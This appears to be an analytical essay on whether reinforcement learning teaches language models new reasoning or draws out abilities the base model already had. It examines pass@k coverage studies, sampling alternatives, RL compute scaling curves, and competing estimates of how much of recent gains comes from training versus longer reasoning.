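Yue and colleagues compared the coverage (pass@k) of models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

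The researchers also followed one 7-billion-weight model through a training run on competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
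| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and coverage of new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the lost coverage may therefore come from training too long on the same problems.

The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models couldn't. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model had missed, but missed four that the base model had solved. The base models' correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. When Yue and colleagues read the answers to 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time,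 they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models, because the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. That check covered only two problems, too few to support such a general conclusion.

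Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation adds new reasoning patterns and reinforcement learning doesn't. But R1 itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, starting from a far larger base model, so the patterns it passed on could have come from that base model or from its later training.

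### Coverage can rise as well as fall

A fall in total coverage can hide newly solved problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. As training continued, a growing number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, which offset this gain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the problems a model can no longer solve after training as well as its final score.

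The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that prolonged reinforcement learning broadened coverage. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both broader and narrower coverage in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. In mathematics, the trained models mostly did better than the originals with one attempt and worse with 1,024. The researchers think large gains generally appear where the base model solves few problems.

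The Qwen model was trained only on mathematics, but it also improved on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solves. Its accuracy with one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its coverage with 1,024 attempts rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. The Gemma model's coverage also rose, but its accuracy with one attempt fell.

Higher coverage at 1,024 attempts still doesn't prove that training created a new way of solving the task. Suppose the base model uses a valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to 64%, even though the base model could already use it. Cheng and colleagues prove that such shifts can broaden or narrow coverage without adding any strategy.

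They also looked directly for new strategies by taking 16 answers from each Qwen model to each of 240 questions and using a language model to group them by "route", the main idea behind the solution. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

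Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model can't use a method. A method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The base model could already use binary search, because it did so on another question in the same study. Training seems to have taught the model to use binary search on a problem where it had rarely or never done so.

### A few choices account for most of the gain

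Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which of a trained model's token choices matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model generate answers, with the trained model occasionally choosing a token. At each position, they used the trained model's top-ranked token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model.

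The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Further tests separated the effect of the opening word from that of the later choices.

| How the answer was written | Accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
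| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The effect of "Alright" is good evidence for elicitation. The word contains no information about the problem, yet it alone recovers 35% of the gain, probably because it leads the base model to answer in a more careful style.

The later choices, most of them ordinary changes of wording, add another 5.2 points but are harder to interpret. Imitating the trained model's more visible habits did not work. The model often uses the word "Wait", but a rule that inserted it at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. The model seems to have learned when a check is useful, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

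The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a solution once something steers it, but not that it already had 96% of the ability. The assisted answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose around 250 tokens in each, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. A club chess player who could ask a grandmaster for two moves in a 50-move game would also win more often, without having a grandmaster's ability. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether training creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

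*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already had. It found that training changed which outputs a model tends to produce without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Representing these errors is a narrow part of reasoning, and a model could learn better strategies without changing how it does so.

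### Can better sampling replace the training?

If training only makes a base model's likely answers likelier, a sampling method should do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling complete answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the model's probability for the answer and α is usually 4. This favours answers that already have a high probability under the model.

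Lowering the temperature, the common way to make a model less random, has a similar effect but works one token at a time, so the result can differ. Suppose opening A leads to one solution, which the model writes 40% of the time, and opening B leads to three solutions, each written 20% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so B is more likely. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions instead gives A 0.16 and B 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is more likely. Karan and Du argue that squaring the probabilities of complete solutions helps reasoning because it favours first steps that lead to at least one very likely solution.

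Nobody can calculate p^α for every possible answer, so the method approximates it. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites the text from there, and compares the base model's probabilities for the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that GRPO achieved. It did slightly better than GRPO on a programming test, although the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics.

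Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from training without Karan and Du's new method. The trained model's answers also averaged only 671 tokens, so Karan and Du matched a modest form of reasoning training, with much shorter chains of thought than R1's.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three other models, starting from a lower temperature than the default. Sharpened sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training on MATH500 and produced no consistent gain on AIME. With sharpened sampling, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% on the 2024 AIME problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems. It scored 16.7% and 13.3% when it always chose the most likely next token, and the trained model scored about 23% on both.

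This is strong evidence against the method as Karan and Du ran it, but weaker evidence against the idea behind it. On AIME, sharpened sampling nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion, so the sampler may have failed to find good answers to which the base model assigns high probability. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sampler as slow to converge because it rewrites at random points, though only a few points in an answer involve a real decision. Zhang and colleagues also tested the sampler under harder conditions. They kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, which made each block more than twice as long. Testing a sampler that concentrates on the uncertain points on AIME would show whether the sampler or the base model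 caused the poor results.

### Can training build new solutions from old skills?

A model may be able to do every step of a solution and still almost never complete it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but a problem it almost never solved is now solvable in a few attempts.

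They tested this with invented algebraic systems, which the models could not have memorised. In one system, the model adds triples of letters position by position and wraps around after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The models trained only on single operations and then attempted tasks with two to five operations. Of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those tasks.

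Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that the base model lacked it. In their example, a base model with a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right has a 0.24% chance of solving the whole problem per attempt. It would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. A search that could check each step would need on average about 17 attempts at single steps to get through all five, compared with about 410 attempts at the whole problem.

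The argument is much stronger for long problems. With 200 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% reduces the average number of attempts needed from about 28,500 to about 7.5. If nothing can check the intermediate steps, repeated sampling quickly becomes impractical as a replacement for training as problems get longer, even though training has added no new kind of step.

Problems that the model never solves remain an obstacle, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to move this boundary in three rounds. In each round they:

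1. sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find out which ones the model could barely solve or not solve at all;
2. trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that boundary;
3. ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and 226 of these became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188 because the trained models failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

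These results don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the teacher's solutions could have supplied the missing ideas. The base scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH500 with one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. If something in the test setup lowered the base models' scores, part of the gain may come from adapting to the setup.

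### How much search does the training replace?

By a rough estimate from Zhang and colleagues' AIME results, reinforcement learning replaced only a modest amount of search. In a larger run, their trained model solved 19.8% of the problems with one attempt, and the base model solved 20.8% with four. With 64 attempts the trained model solved 51.9%, about as many as the base model with 128. At 256 attempts each, the two were level. Because the trained model's answers were twice as long, its single attempt used half as many tokens as the base model's four, and its 64 attempts used as many as the base model's 128.

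But pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, which someone using the base model on a new maths problem doesn't have. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model wrote at least one correct answer to 30.0% of the problems, but a majority vote over those attempts got only 16.7% right. The trained model got 19.3% right with a single attempt, using about an eighth of the tokens. Sampling and voting therefore did not replace the training, though the base model is a much better substitute where a reliable check exists.

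All these experiments used small models, and most used short training runs. Yue and colleagues followed a model with 7 billion weights through 450 steps, which involved about 460,000 answers. R1-Zero learned from more than ten times as many answers, and its base model was almost a hundred times as large. Longer training could matter because practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a very hard one until correct answers begin to appear, and training can then reinforce them directly. A short run may end before this happens. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually overtake the base model when both are allowed many attempts. *ProRL* suggests that it can, but coverage fell in Yue and colleagues' own longer run, so extra steps alone are not enough.

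## How does performance grow with reinforcement learning compute?

Whether longer training runs would add more depends on how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI published a chart of this for o1 in September 2024, next to its chart of test-time compute. Both show o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME rising in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis without numbers, so the training chart doesn't show how much compute o1's training took or how that compared with pre-training. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, but did not explain how.

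### A curve with a ceiling

Accuracy can't pass 100%, so a straight line on such a chart must bend eventually. To find out where, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps, and fitted this curve to the average success rate R:

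R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the reinforcement learning compute and R₀ is the initial success rate. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is then 0.40 at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 at 30,000 and 0.56 at 90,000. The first tripling of compute adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6. All further training adds at most 4 more.

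Pre-training studies usually fit a power law, which is not S-shaped. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run and got a ceiling of 1.0 or 0.74, depending on which early data they included. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with either choice of data, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted the rest closely. This was a fairly easy test. The fitted values imply that the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point, so the second half could add only about three points. The result is good evidence that the method can detect when a run is levelling off, but weaker evidence that it can predict a steep climb.

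### What moves the ceiling

Some of the changes that most affected the ceiling also use more compute. The table gives the fitted values for Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, ScaleRL, and three variations on it.

| Training run | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) | Steepness (B) | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
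| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, though it had also taken more compute to pre-train.

The other large effects came from details of the algorithm. During training, some chips generate answers while others update the weights. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which matters because the algorithm compares them. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula that limits how far an update can move the model also raised the ceiling considerably.

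Khatri and colleagues found that other choices, such as how to scale the advantages and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Sending each new set of weights immediately to the chips that generate answers, instead of alternating between generation and training, also left fewer chips idle and so saved a lot of compute.

The two groups are less distinct than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists the choice between alternating and continuous updates among those that barely affect the ceiling, but an appendix lists it among the few that do affect it. The abstract also puts the selection of practice problems in the efficiency group, but in one comparison the model reached a higher ceiling when training dropped problems it already solved at least 90% of the time.

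A component's effect also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in ScaleRL, every version approached the same ceiling, to within their margin of error of 0.02. The precision fix gained 9 points in the original recipe. In the finished recipe it still helped the larger model but made little difference to the smaller one, so a test in that recipe alone would have made it seem unimportant.

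### Which improvements could more compute replace?

The three parameters of the curve correspond to different compute-equivalent gains, here counting reinforcement learning compute. Take the worked example again, with a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours:

- A recipe that halves C_mid has a gain of 2x at every score, because the old recipe always needs twice as much compute.
- A recipe that raises B from 1 to 2 reaches 0.56 at 30,000 GPU-hours instead of 90,000, a gain of 3x. The gain is C / C_mid, so it grows to 10x at 100,000 GPU-hours. Below the midpoint the steeper recipe does worse.
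- A recipe that raises A to 0.7 eventually reaches scores above 0.6. The old recipe never does, so at those scores the gain is infinite.

By the counterfactual test, anything that raises the ceiling counts as a new method. This is odd for the precision fix, which reduces rounding errors and involves no idea about reasoning, and equally odd for longer answers, which most people would call more computation.

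Reinforcement learning compute qualifies as a compute axis because increasing it has a regular effect on performance. But the size of that effect depends on A, B and C_mid, and the recipe helps to set all three. Doubling C improves performance a lot with one recipe and barely at all with another that has already levelled off, so no share of the improvement can be attributed to compute independently of the method.

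C also combines different uses of compute. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips generated answers and 16 updated the weights, so most of the hardware was doing something close to repeated sampling. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats search, learning and feedback as separate uses of compute and studies how to divide a roughly fixed budget among them. Feedback can take substantial compute when another model has to score each step.

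Khatri and colleagues present their findings as an application of the bitter lesson, because recipes that perform better with little compute can perform worse with a lot. But none of the recipes contains more mathematical knowledge than the others, so the results do not test Sutton's claim about human knowledge.

### Straight line or S-shaped curve?

Most training runs stop before they level off, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore use a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

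R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the score. The line approximates a short stretch of the S-shaped curve. At the midpoint of that curve, the slope is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per tenfold increase, so the slope also depends on the recipe.

In the worked example, the line through the midpoint has a slope of 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute. At twice the midpoint's compute, the line predicts 0.469 and the curve 0.467, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. At ten times the midpoint's compute, the line predicts 0.63, which is above the ceiling, and the curve 0.56.

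Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas in October 2026. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted those first steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

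Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning. This test was harder than the one Khatri and colleagues used because its benchmarks came from outside the training data, but it covered only a doubling of compute. Forecasts about AI progress usually involve increases of ten times or more, and over that range neither formula has been tested much on problems unlike those the model trained on.

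Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model in which training shifts probability towards valid strategies. The derivation explains why either formula can fit a limited stretch of training, but it gives no reason to trust either one far beyond that.

### Pre-training changes the slope

Shen and colleagues used chess to study how the two stages of training interact, because it allowed them to do many complete training runs. They pre-trained models of up to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

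Models that predicted human moves better after pre-training also solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. More pre-training data also made the reinforcement learning curve steeper, with b rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight language model pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

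A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't treat pre-training and reinforcement learning compute as interchangeable. If reinforcement learning starts too early, the model is still poor and improves slowly. When performance was measured by success in one attempt, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million weights. Further pre-training was often the better use of compute for increasing the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

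The best share of the total budget to spend on reinforcement learning may not keep rising as the budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) includes a middle stage of training on worked solutions, and in that model the best share first rises and then falls.

### Ord's estimate of 10,000x

None of these studies compares reinforcement learning with test-time compute at the scale of a commercial model. Ord tried to do so in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), using OpenAI's charts. The compute axes for o1 have no numbers, but he could tell that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute but only from about 33% to 66% with reinforcement learning compute. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many orders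 of magnitude of compute. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Ord's figure is rounded. If 100 times the training compute adds 33 points, adding 60 points takes about 4,000 times as much. A second chart, which OpenAI showed when it launched o3, comes closer to Ord's figure. In it, accuracy on AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as compute increases by a factor of 10,000. Epoch AI argues that this chart's axis almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute would be unlikely to have scored 25% on AIME.

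Ord also checked his estimate by comparing models. Under his rule, ten times the reinforcement learning compute should improve performance about as much as three times the test-time compute. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar on two other benchmarks, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase, which Ord infers and OpenAI has not confirmed. Newer models may also have better data or a better base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

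One plausible reason for the low returns is that reinforcement learning gives the model a single reward for thousands of tokens, whereas pre-training gives it a correct answer at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

### When does cheap growth end?

Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile despite its low returns because it initially used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase makes it equal to pre-training and raises the total by a further 82%. The one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected most leading developers to have room after GPT-5 for about one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok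 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in July 2025.

Outsiders know little about how much compute other models used for reinforcement learning relative to pre-training. Estimates differ even for DeepSeek's models, which are the best documented. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, while Epoch AI estimated about 20% for R1.

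Epoch AI had earlier forecast that reinforcement learning compute would stop growing tenfold every few months once it reached the size of the largest training runs. It would then grow at about 4x a year, in line with total training compute. At the slope Ord reads from the o1 chart, growing tenfold every four months, the interval between o1 and o3, would add about 50 points a year on a test like AIME, and growing 4x a year would still add about 10.

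Ord is more pessimistic. He estimates that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is far out of reach. But he gets this figure by multiplying his 10,000x rule by an exchange rate between training and test-time compute that comes partly from Jones's experiments with the board game Hex. An error in either the rule or the exchange rate would change the answer by orders of magnitude.

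### Would a better recipe change the estimate?

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) that Ord's data are too limited to support strong conclusions. He had estimated the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. It also pointed out that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost, so its recipe has probably improved since o1 and o3.

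This objection could change the estimate greatly, because the slope determines how many orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning compute are needed. If a better recipe doubled the slope of o1's training curve, matching the gain from 100 times the test-time compute would take 100 times the reinforcement learning compute instead of 10,000 times.

But the comparison with GRPO doesn't establish that OpenAI achieved such an improvement. Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI used for o1 or o3, and their GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's recipe was closer to that baseline or to ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues' results also give some support to Ord, since each combination of model and recipe had a performance ceiling, and a steeper curve reaches its ceiling sooner.

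Epoch AI agrees with Ord that adding test-time compute is often more efficient than reinforcement learning for problems a model can already solve that way. It adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of test-time compute. The compute needed by the two methods can't be compared on those tasks, so the 10,000x figure can apply only where both methods reach the same score.

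The two also disagree about how long the extra cost of answering will last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, both for one attempt and for at least one success in 16. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks it had not trained on. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on AIME the model for a period solved problems with far fewer tokens before its answers lengthened again.

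These results support the claim that reinforcement learning has regular returns at a large scale. They don't test Ord's exchange rate, because Meta measured training in steps, and the compute per step changes as answers get longer or shorter. For pre-training, Meta did compare compute, and found that its new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capabilities. Meta's announcement gives no similar figure to show how much its reinforcement learning recipe improved.

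## How much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the extra computation?

A developer could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers by testing a model before and after training at a range of compute budgets. Outsiders seldom have both versions, so they work from published benchmark scores. Two analyses in 2025 used the same scores for Anthropic's Claude models, but one attributed about half of the improvement to training and the other attributed between 8% and 37%, depending on the benchmark.

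### Converting scores into pre-training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models in four steps:

1. They collected benchmark scores and estimates of training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its pre-training compute.
3. They found the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, which gives the pre-training compute a conventional model would need to reach it.
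4. They divided that figure by the training compute of the reasoning model's conventional counterpart.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9x. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. The two researchers repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on two mathematics benchmarks. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value around 10x.

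An S-shaped curve makes such estimates very sensitive near the top, where a few points of error in a score can change the result severalfold. Suppose every tenfold increase in pre-training compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by four, and the conventional model scores 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A reasoning model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1, so its gain is equivalent to 10x more pre-training compute. At 70% the gain would be only about 4x, and at 90%, 38x.

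Ho and Berg give other reasons why their estimates are highly uncertain. They had few models to fit each curve with, and some models may have seen the test questions in training. They also had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model came from. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

Another problem probably makes the gain look too small. Newer models in a family are pre-trained with better methods as well as more compute, but on the curve the whole improvement counts as an effect of compute. This makes pre-training compute look more effective than it is, so the curve underestimates how much a conventional model would need to achieve the same gain.

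The 10x figure also applies only to certain tasks. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their conventional counterparts on all the benchmarks it tracks, and about 10% of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, so the gain there was close to 1x. Most of the other benchmarks improved by more than 5 percentage points, but developers and testers favour closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

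### Two ways to divide the same Claude scores

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a long chain of thought, which helps separate the effects of training and test-time compute. Epoch AI credited training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and test-time compute with the further improvement from extended thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Since compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain means about 3.2x from each.

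But the training also made ordinary answers longer. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) therefore compared the models at equal token counts.

Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and drew a straight line through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell slightly below this line. He attributed the vertical gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the line to training, and the rise along the line beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token count to longer reasoning.

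| Benchmark | Points from training at equal tokens | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the longer ordinary answers. On MATH level 5, the chains of thought were up to 30 times as long as the base model's answers, so a gain of 28 points works out to about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, writing two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. If those points count as an effect of training, as they did in Epoch AI's split, training's share rises from 18% to between 34% and 44%. The rest of the disagreement may come from the units, because equal multiples of compute do not produce equal percentage-point gains.

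Ord assumed, like Ho and Berg, that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, the gap at equal tokens would include that improvement, and the true effect of reasoning training would be even smaller than he estimated. This is a good defence of his figures for training, but less clearly of his figures for longer reasoning, since a better base model might also have made better use of a long chain of reasoning.

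The straight line is a weaker part of the analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer tokens than any version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Ord has to extend the line beyond the data to reach its token count. On the mock AIME, the extended line comes close to zero, where scores must flatten out. Ord acknowledges that an S-shaped curve would be more accurate there, but says that longer reasoning still accounts for most of the gain with any such curve. His data also cover only one family of models. He would like to know what happens between successive generations of reasoning models, but public releases don't separate reinforcement learning from the other changes developers make.

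### Credit depends on the order of the changes

Ord's analysis shows how much better the new model scores at the old model's token count, but not how the old model would score at the new model's. The split between method and computation can depend heavily on that missing score. The example below combines Ord's gains on MATH level 5 with a starting score of 40% and an invented value for the missing score.

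| | Ordinary number of tokens | 30 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 45% (invented) |
| New method | 46% | 74% |

The total improvement is 34 points. Ord changes the method first, which adds 6 points, and then increases the tokens, which adds 28. If the tokens increase first, they add only 5 points and the new method then adds 29. Both "most of the gain came from computation" and "most of the gain came from the method" are therefore fair descriptions of the same four scores.

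Of the 34 points, 23 appear only when both changes are made together. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, credits each change with its average contribution over the possible orders of adding them. This gives 17.5 points to the method and 16.5 to the tokens. The split is nearly even because the convention divides joint gains equally, so it provides no new evidence about what caused them. Similarly, in chess, about half of the gain from faster hardware depended on alpha-beta.

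The order would hardly matter if the missing score were 70%. The method would add 6 points if it came first and 4 if it came second, and longer answers would account for most of the gain in either case. Ord's conclusion that most gains came from longer reasoning is therefore sound as a claim about the compute used per answer, but it doesn't establish that the old model could have made the same gains with the same amount of compute.

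### What can a conventional model do with more tokens?

A model without reasoning training can't easily write a useful chain 30 times as long as its normal answer. To measure how well it would score with that much computation, researchers usually let it write many separate answers instead.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a 70-billion-weight Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave the Instruct model up to 256 samples per question and tried several ways of choosing or revising answers, including majority voting, but did not use a separately trained verifier. The Instruct model improved with more samples but never matched the distilled model's accuracy, even with over ten times as much compute. It was competitive only at very small compute budgets.

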